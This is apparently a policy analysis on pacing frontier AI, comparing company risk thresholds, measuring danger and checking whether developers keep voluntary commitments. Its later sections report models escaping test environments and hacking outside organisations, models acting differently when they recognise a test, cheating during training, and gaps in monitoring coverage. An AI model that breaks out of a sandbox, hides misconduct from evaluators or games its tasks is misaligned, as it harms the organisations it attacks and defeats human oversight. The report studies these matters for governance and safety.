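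About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even on the very generous assumption that AI would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This is a rough calculation, and nobody knows whether a year's delay would achieve that. But someone who takes Soares's figures seriously can favour delay while believing everything Amodei hopes for from AI. Supporters of pacing also point out that they aren't giving up much present speed. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to declining to strap a rocket engine to it.

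A delay could increase the danger if a less careful rival took the lead, which is the Trump administration's main objection. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said on 13 September, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), and Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* adds that treaties don't stop determined states. Five recognised countries had nuclear weapons when the Nonproliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article argues that American protection did more than the treaty to dissuade others. That may be true, but President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, so the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons has succeeded, though not completely.

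Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI consists of and how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance. He also asks why anyone should assume that the leading country would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. These questions are a good reply to people who want to win the race whatever the consequences, but they are less help to a government that has to decide how large a lead it can safely lose.

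A pause may also never end. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter promised to fight "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". His worry is reasonable, because no test can prove that a system will never misbehave, and officials who permit a disaster usually suffer more than those who delay a benefit. Biology offers a hopeful precedent. In 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on precautions for different levels of risk, and resumed most of the work. But they were a fairly small group, and little money was at stake. A pause in AI would probably need both a technical test and an expiry date that Congress could extend.

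Finally, whoever administers a slowdown gains power over everyone it slows. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition does harm but objects to letting him set the speed. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, was winning the race in Karpf's view. An agreement among the leading companies could preserve their positions even if safety was their only motive. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that the signatories he knows sincerely agree with what they signed. That addresses the charge of hype but leaves the objection about power unanswered. Mowshowitz concedes that pacing means giving some group a collective say over the direction of AI, and wants people to work out how to do so most safely. Sanders and Casar propose a public agency, which would be independent of Anthropic, though not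 of the president.

### What the polls measured

In a September 2026 poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". AP's December report doesn't give the full question or the number of people interviewed. NORC normally uses a panel recruited to represent American adults, so the result probably reflects opinion that month fairly well.

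Wiblin cites similar figures without naming the pollsters: 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. The last figure is close to the result of a Gallup survey of about 3,000 adults in spring 2025, a year before the break-ins. Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security", so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of their personal information.

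These answers are good evidence of unease but much weaker evidence of support for any of the four demands, because people can think AI is moving too fast for different reasons. Irreplaceable itself campaigns on jobs, children's safety and electricity bills as well as human survival. A worker afraid of losing her job might want retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would do much to stop a model from escaping. The questions also left out the downsides that opponents stress, such as a Chinese lead or a fall in pension savings.

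Wiblin expects campaigners to settle on "ban superintelligence" as their slogan after the next serious incident, because it is easy to explain. Such a ban might well win a majority in a poll. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would still support the ban if it covered a model they already used at work.

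## Whether a common scale of danger can be written and measured

A ban on superintelligence, a federal review, an outside audit and a company's own framework all depend on someone deciding when a model is dangerous. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee thinks ministers answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. Testers can find out what a model can do, but they cannot settle how much danger the public should accept. At present, each developer answers both questions for its own models.

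### Five companies' thresholds

The frameworks of the five leading American developers differ both in wording and in what they are meant to measure. The table paraphrases one dated version of each because the companies revise them often.

| Developer and version | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this unaided against many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | High: gives a novice real help in making a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to make a highly dangerous new one | Covered indirectly, by how much the model speeds up AI research |
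| Anthropic, February 2026 | No formal threshold | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of weapon. CB-2: significantly helps expert-backed teams to make new ones far more destructive than past catastrophes | Staff rely heavily on a system that has access to sensitive assets and some ability to act covertly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives attackers enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives actors with low or medium resources that much help | The company cannot rule out that the model would undermine human control |
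| Meta, February 2025 | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario, such as an unaided break-in to a well-protected corporate network | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario involving such weapons | Not covered until a later framework |
| xAI, August 2025 | Tests of skill and refusal; no stated level of dangerous skill | Must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Must lie less than half the time on a test of honesty |

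OpenAI's levels mostly describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's describe the harm that would follow, and xAI's two numerical limits describe how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. A model could therefore be very good at designing weapons and still pass xAI's test by refusing to discuss them. The test is also less strict than it looks, because if a model answers 5% of restricted requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 different wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

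Meta's word "uniquely" makes its scale depend on what other models can already do. The first model able to break into a protected network might count as critical, and an equally capable model a month later might not. OpenAI compares biological help with the tools available in 2021, so its standard doesn't loosen as other companies' models improve. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* adds that Meta requires a model to have every capability a threat scenario needs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic may act when only some of them are present.

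Loss of control has the vaguest thresholds, although it is the danger that the break-ins of 2026 brought to public attention. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI put autonomous replication, bypassing safety mechanisms and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) among its research categories, which cover areas that the company did not yet understand, or could not yet test, well enough to treat like cyberattacks or weapons.

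Even one company can have more than one definition. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The framework describes cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. That wording would cover a model that makes mediocre criminals competent, even if the model could not defeat a hardened system by itself.

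### One model under six systems

Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. It has found several unknown flaws in popular software, but it usually fails against the best-protected systems, such as those that control a power grid. The company frameworks and the federal review would treat it roughly as follows:

| System | Evidence | Likely result | Who decides |
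|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking exercises and expert judgement | At least High, so safeguards before deployment; Critical if it can defeat many hardened systems, so safeguards during development too | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests, with no formal level to compare them against | Whatever restrictions the company chooses | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
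| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests, then a fuller assessment | An alert first; if the model reaches the threshold, better security for the weights and a written case for safe release | Internal governance body |
| Meta | Whether the model uniquely enables a scenario | No release if it helps significantly; a halt to development if it uniquely enables the scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Senior leaders |
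| xAI | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | Release once its safeguards work well enough | The company, with a "risk owner" for each area |
| Federal review | Classified cyber benchmark | If covered, a voluntary review of up to 30 days | Director of the National Security Agency |

The federal system is the only one here that applies a single test to several companies' models, but outsiders cannot compare its results with anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order did not itself define a covered frontier model, and left unclear which organisations should do what to build the benchmark and with what resources. The result is also a legal category, covered or not covered, with no published degrees of danger, so a model just above the line would get the same label as one far above it.

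GPT-6 Astra shows how a company classified a real model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. The company had classified earlier systems at High, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026).

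"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard of proof because doubt raises the rating. Anthropic wrote in its June system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's test results, that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both companies may have been right by their own rules, but these labels don't show whether Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5, because one concerns hacking and the other biology and chemistry, and the companies treated doubt differently.

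Limiting the comparison to biology makes the companies' danger levels only slightly easier to compare. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern new weapons, but CB-2 also requires the potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes. A model that helped an expert make a new pathogen about as dangerous as anthrax might therefore be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic. The two scales measure different things, so no formula can convert one to the other.

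OpenAI's labels cannot always be compared with its older ones either. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) reports that the company rated GPT-4o low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and o1, released later in 2024, medium risk. OpenAI abolished both levels in April 2025 and kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that every decent model was at least Medium by then, but argues that the lower levels had helped people compare models and think about where the line should be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

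### Grades for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

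Almost none of the companies said in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or at what level of capability they would stop development. These gaps matter most for a common scale. Without a stated tolerance, a reader who sees "High" knows that the company will add safeguards but not how much danger may remain afterwards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes the 2025 version because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

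The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 was broader. Independent experts graded companies on 33 indicators in six areas, giving Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. No company scored above a D on planning for existential safety, meaning the survival of humanity. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so companies may distrust its choice of criteria, but it published them and readers can dispute individual ones.

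Neither exercise measured how dangerous any model was. Stelling's team graded documents, and a company can write an excellent document that its staff ignore. The percentages also depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria, so a score of 35% doesn't mean a company is 35% safe. The results are better evidence of what the documents leave out, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a risk tolerance.

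### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear and biological safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned paper from November 2026, proposes replacing the private thresholds with one government scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have to check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into practice.

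*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* bases its other proposals on a common scale of danger. It argues that without one, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce and courts are less sure how to assign liability. It offers the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as models to copy.

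The nuclear categories depend largely on arithmetic. Under the department's 1992 standard, a facility with 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 falls into category 3, where an accident would have serious effects only nearby. With 900 grams it enters category 2, where the effects could spread across the site. If a facility holds several materials, its staff divide the amount of each by that material's threshold and add the results. A total of 1 or more puts the facility in the higher category, so half the threshold amount of plutonium and half the threshold amount of another material are enough.

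No such sum exists for AI. A model with half the hacking skill that an attack requires might be harmless, or it might need only a better planning program to become dangerous. Its skills can also depend on each other, so a small improvement in correcting its own mistakes could turn many failed attacks into successful ones. A model's abilities also vary with its instructions, its tools and the time it has to work, unlike the physical properties of a gram of plutonium, which are the same whoever holds it.

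Biosafety levels are a closer comparison. CDC guidance sets out four levels of laboratory precautions, and scientists normally handle Ebola virus at level 4. But the right level depends on the work as well as the microbe. Laboratories could run routine diagnostic tests for the COVID-19 virus at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow it. An AI scale could likewise set different levels for a model in a sealed test, a model with internet access and a model that anyone can download. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. If so, a scale that rated only a model's abilities would miss much of the danger.

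Biologists have two other advantages. They can often study how an organism has already behaved in people or animals, and a virus doesn't act differently because it recognises the laboratory. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* also quotes experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a capability that others can use and improve. This objection applies mostly to what happens after the rating. A nuclear operator can use a hazard level to decide how to store its plutonium, but rating an AI model comes too late to control copies of its weights that people have already downloaded.

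The six-month deadline is very ambitious. Congress told NIST in January 2021 to write a voluntary risk management framework for AI. NIST finished it two years later, and it set no danger levels. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a proposal from OpenAI, objected that there were no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement or even cyber and weapons capability. It was also uneasy that the government would develop those methods together with the companies being measured. A government hazard scale would face the same shortage of methods. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), AI capability in cybersecurity doubles every five months. At that rate, it would more than double in the six months the agencies have to write the scale.

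Checking the levels against real incidents is one of the plan's better ideas. If the scale gave a low rating to the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, the agencies would know the scale was flawed. But the incidents so far have done limited damage, so they are much more useful for setting the lower levels than the top ones.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, doubts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that one licensing body could deal with the full range of AI risks. The November proposal partly avoids this problem by covering three dangers and leaving out broader effects such as job losses. It would still work better with a separate rating for each danger, because a single number would not show whether a model needed tighter control over hacking, biology or its own behaviour.

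### What a test can establish

Some lawmakers and companies would measure danger by the harm caused. Casper's group defined a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, figures it took from existing laws on frontier AI. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says that similar limits in Anthropic's proposal mirror California's language. The numbers are clear, but officials can count casualties only after an attack. To apply the limits beforehand, they still have to infer from tests what a model might do.

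The usual cyber test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). These scores are good evidence of rapid improvement, but much weaker evidence of how close either model was to being able to shut down a hospital, because a practice system usually has no staff who notice the intruder and respond. Scores also have little room to rise above 76%, so such a test soon stops distinguishing between the best models.

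METR has had the same trouble with a more ambitious measure, a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. It later corrected its method, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. In May, when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had just reached "at least 16" hours, METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A law that required safeguards for models with horizons above 20 hours would therefore have been unenforceable with METR's tests at the time.

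Long tasks are expensive to write and to test on people, so there are few of them. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. If a model solved about half of those 31, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 32% to 68% for its true success rate on such tasks. This calculation assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of dangerous work, which they probably are not. Adding hundreds of programming tasks would narrow the range but would not test whether the model could help make a pathogen.

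Models can also recognise tests. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The best models are now considerably more capable.

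Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is evidence that some models do. Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule it had been given, and reported in 2025 that the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that the model misbehaved less when it reasoned that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not have carried over to real use. Reading a model's reasoning helps researchers notice when this happens, but Nat Purser, the audit advocate, told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

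Given these problems, capability tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model breaks into a realistic network during a test, it has the ability to do so, whatever the test's statistical weaknesses. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have held back.

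### Why a rough scale may still be worth having

A common scale doesn't need to be precise to improve on five private ones. Hurricane categories are based only on wind speed, though flooding often kills more people. Katrina had weakened to category 3 when it reached Louisiana in 2005, and it killed more than a thousand people. Forecasters still use the categories because people along the coast understand them, and they issue separate warnings about flooding. An AI scale could likewise help people compare models and decide which need closer inspection, provided nobody treated a low rating as a guarantee of safety.

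The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that clear risk tiers can help developers, regulators and the public discuss how much risk is acceptable. Such discussion is difficult when "High" means something different at each company. Shared levels would also make it harder for a developer to redefine a threshold as its new model approaches it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can agree on which safeguards a certain ability would require even if they disagree about how soon AI will have it. It presents voluntary thresholds as a way to test rules and build support for them before regulators adopt them.

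OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards and wrote that progress beyond "successive capability thresholds" should require proof of sufficient safeguards.

Developers are already trying out a shared scale for a narrower problem, jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a system for rating them. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score matters most and limits the effect of the others on the final rating, which runs from low to critical.

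This scale could have clarified the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon's claim of Mythos-level capabilities suggests a score of 3 for added ability. Anthropic's reply about similar work-arounds in other models suggests a score nearer 0, because the scale excludes abilities attackers can already get elsewhere. The companies would still have disagreed, but officials could have seen that the dispute was about one measurable thing and commissioned a test before ordering a shutdown.

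The draft also shares a weakness with Meta's framework. The baseline moves as models and hacking tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score 3 in 2026 and 0 in 2028. A moving baseline is sensible for a security team deciding what to fix first, but it would be perverse in a law, because the rating would fall as dangerous abilities became more common. A government scale would need at least one fixed measure alongside the relative one.

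A common scale also creates a risk that an error in the single official test would affect everyone. If five companies use different tests, one may notice a danger that the others miss. The government could reduce that risk by changing the test often and letting companies or examiners raise a rating on other evidence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), Senator Cantwell's plan calls for measurable standards that the government would update regularly, which would at least keep an outdated test from becoming permanent.

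The hardest choice is what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule is safer than waiting for proof, but as models improve, it could put nearly all of them in the top category, and the scale would no longer distinguish between them. As a compromise, uncertainty could trigger temporary safeguards and a deadline for better tests, with a permanent restriction only if those tests confirm the danger. The agencies could begin with cyberattacks, where they already have a benchmark and models have attacked real systems, instead of waiting until they can measure loss of control equally well.

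## Whether companies keep to guardrails that nobody enforces

A danger rating helps only if the developer acts on it, which may mean holding back a model that took months to build. Recent state laws require some of this, but there is no penalty for breaking the commitments of 2023, the Accord or much of what companies write in their own frameworks. Critics of self-regulation cite promises that companies have withdrawn and the break-ins of 2026, while defenders cite expensive pauses that no law required. It is hard to estimate from these examples how often companies do what they promised.

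### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

The best-known withdrawn promise is Anthropic's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set precautions for each. Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to take those precautions, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

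Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to have its risk reports reviewed by outsiders without major conflicts of interest.

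Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company preferred to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would become an industry standard or shape legislation, but this had only partly happened.

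This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the argument is reasonable on its own terms. But Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and people acted on the promise it made then. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he still thinks it broke promises that others had relied on and made later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach.

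It isn't publicly known whether any model had come close to the old trigger. If none had, Anthropic changed the rule before it had to give anything up to follow it. That is more honest than ignoring the rule, but it means outsiders never saw whether the company would have kept its promise.

Anthropic has kept at least one smaller promise. In February it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded, though, and the goal never required it to hold back a model.

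### What went wrong during testing

The break-ins happened while developers or their partners were measuring how well models could hack. To measure this accurately, they ran the models without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. These are the main cases involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models:

| Incident | What happened | Who found it | When the public learned | What changed |
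|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July 2026 | Models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data | Hugging Face; OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI tightened isolation and extended its monitoring to tests |
| Three Claude models, from April 2026 | Models attacked outside organisations over an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open | Anthropic, searching old test records | 30 July | Anthropic paused tests, added a live monitor and wrote rules for outside testers |
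| An early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | The model broke into other organisations' systems | Anthropic, in August, while gathering records for METR | September | Anthropic searched about 481 million records |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | The model took unauthorised actions on the internet, to which the testers had deliberately connected it | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | Anthropic began an investigation |

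Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse also got out during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. They had the damaged system repaired and the evaluations resumed, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face.

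OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the models in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

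Anthropic was slower to find its incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. The dates support this criticism. The April case had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January case, which the office did not yet know about, for about seven.

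The companies told the public fairly quickly once they knew, but Anthropic's first explanation was too favorable to its models. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. After more study, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers altered the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation, it was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction and agreeing to an independent investigation by METR.

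### Pauses that no law required

Both companies also held back work that they could legally have continued:

| What the company held back | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, after the July break-in | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, after another escape on 20 September | Ended on 1 October |
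| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Mostly resumed by 31 August, with some environments still paused then |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Delayed until January at the earliest |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The public learned only on 23 October that it was over, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* shows.

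These steps cost money. In August experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4–15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimated that running its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. The delays may have been more expensive than either, but the company published no figure for them. It cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) mentions reports that tests led to the cancellation, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

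None of this proves that the companies were putting the public first. OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so even a purely self-interested company would have wanted to pause and fix its security. Members of Congress were questioning both companies, and both remembered what the Commerce Department had done in June. A pause during a scandal is therefore weak evidence of how a company would act without outside scrutiny.

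Anthropic's earlier decisions are more informative because it made them before the public knew of any break-in. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But Anthropic described these steps at the end of August, when it had good reason to look careful, and an outsider would need its internal records to confirm them.

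The November delay shows how easily people can lose track of a voluntary commitment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back the next model's training. Anthropic could delay that training as promised and still release a model it had already trained, so anyone checking in January needs to know which promise it made. Nolan also reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from model building to areas such as alignment and security, which would be costly for as long as they stay there.

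Apart from the cancelled release, these pauses were short. The longest with a stated length is Anthropic's current delay of at least six weeks.

### Scores for earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 and nine that joined later. They split each of the eight commitments into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

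OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, compared with an average of 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that counted. A company might still guard its weights well without disclosing how. OpenAI's high score doesn't conflict with the break-in a year later, because the 2023 commitments barely covered models escaping from tests. The study is most useful for finding promises that a company has given outsiders no way to check.

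The Seoul promises of 2024 are easier to check because they had a deadline. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and by December 2025 METR had found published frameworks from only twelve. xAI produced a draft on time and promised an updated version within three months, but took about six.

Google's case is harder to judge. It let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and about three weeks later published a model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had labelled the March version experimental, so the dispute was partly about whether making it available counted as a release.

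Anthropic publishes an account, last updated in July 2026, of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Researchers can start there, but it is a self-assessment.

### Why nobody can calculate a compliance rate

To work out how often a company keeps its rules, one would divide the number of times it complied by the number of times a rule applied. Outsiders know neither number. They hear about pauses that a company chose to announce and failures that somebody found and disclosed. Counting those can even put companies in the wrong order, as these invented figures show:

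| | Times a rule applied | Times the company complied | Compliance made public | Failures made public | Apparent rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 60 | 30 | 4 | 88% | 60% |
| Company B | 100 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 47% | 90% |

Company B is much more reliable, but it looks worse because it discloses every failure and rarely boasts. Real developers may be misjudged in a similar way. Anthropic found the January incident only because it was assembling records for an outside reviewer. A company that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or it may not have looked for them.

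OpenAI is still searching for unauthorised activity by its agents, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* adds that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, and that the Hugging Face attack remained the most serious case it had identified. Many of the other cases may have been trivial. The total also depends on how far the search has got, as well as on how the agents behaved.

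An incident rate is useful only if it is calculated over the right set of records. Of the 141,000 evaluation runs in Anthropic's July search, six led to the three incidents it reported, or about 1 in 23,500. Its later search covered 481 million records and re-identified seven such runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The lower rate doesn't mean Claude had become thousands of times safer, because the second search included huge numbers of records in which the model probably had no chance to attack anyone.

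Aviation has dealt with the same problem. NASA collects voluntary reports of near misses from pilots and others, and warns that nobody should use them to calculate how often such events happen. Many airlines separately analyse data that their aircraft record on ordinary flights, so they can count the uneventful ones too. For an AI developer, comparable records would include:

- every occasion on which a safety rule applied, with the test result, the decision, the person who made it and any exception
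- the share of training, testing and internal use that monitors covered
- every incident and near miss, with the dates on which it happened, somebody noticed it and the company disclosed it
- every version of each policy, with the reasons for changes

An outside examiner could then choose cases at random instead of accepting the company's selection. The second item matters because monitoring may not cover everything. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examined OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75–94% of the internal activity by OpenAI's more capable agents was eligible for monitoring. Up to about a quarter of that activity could therefore have gone unmonitored.

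That review also shows how much the public still has to take on trust. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let the company redact sensitive material. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted and had not verified its fixes. METR had better terms for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and it could tell readers whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions.

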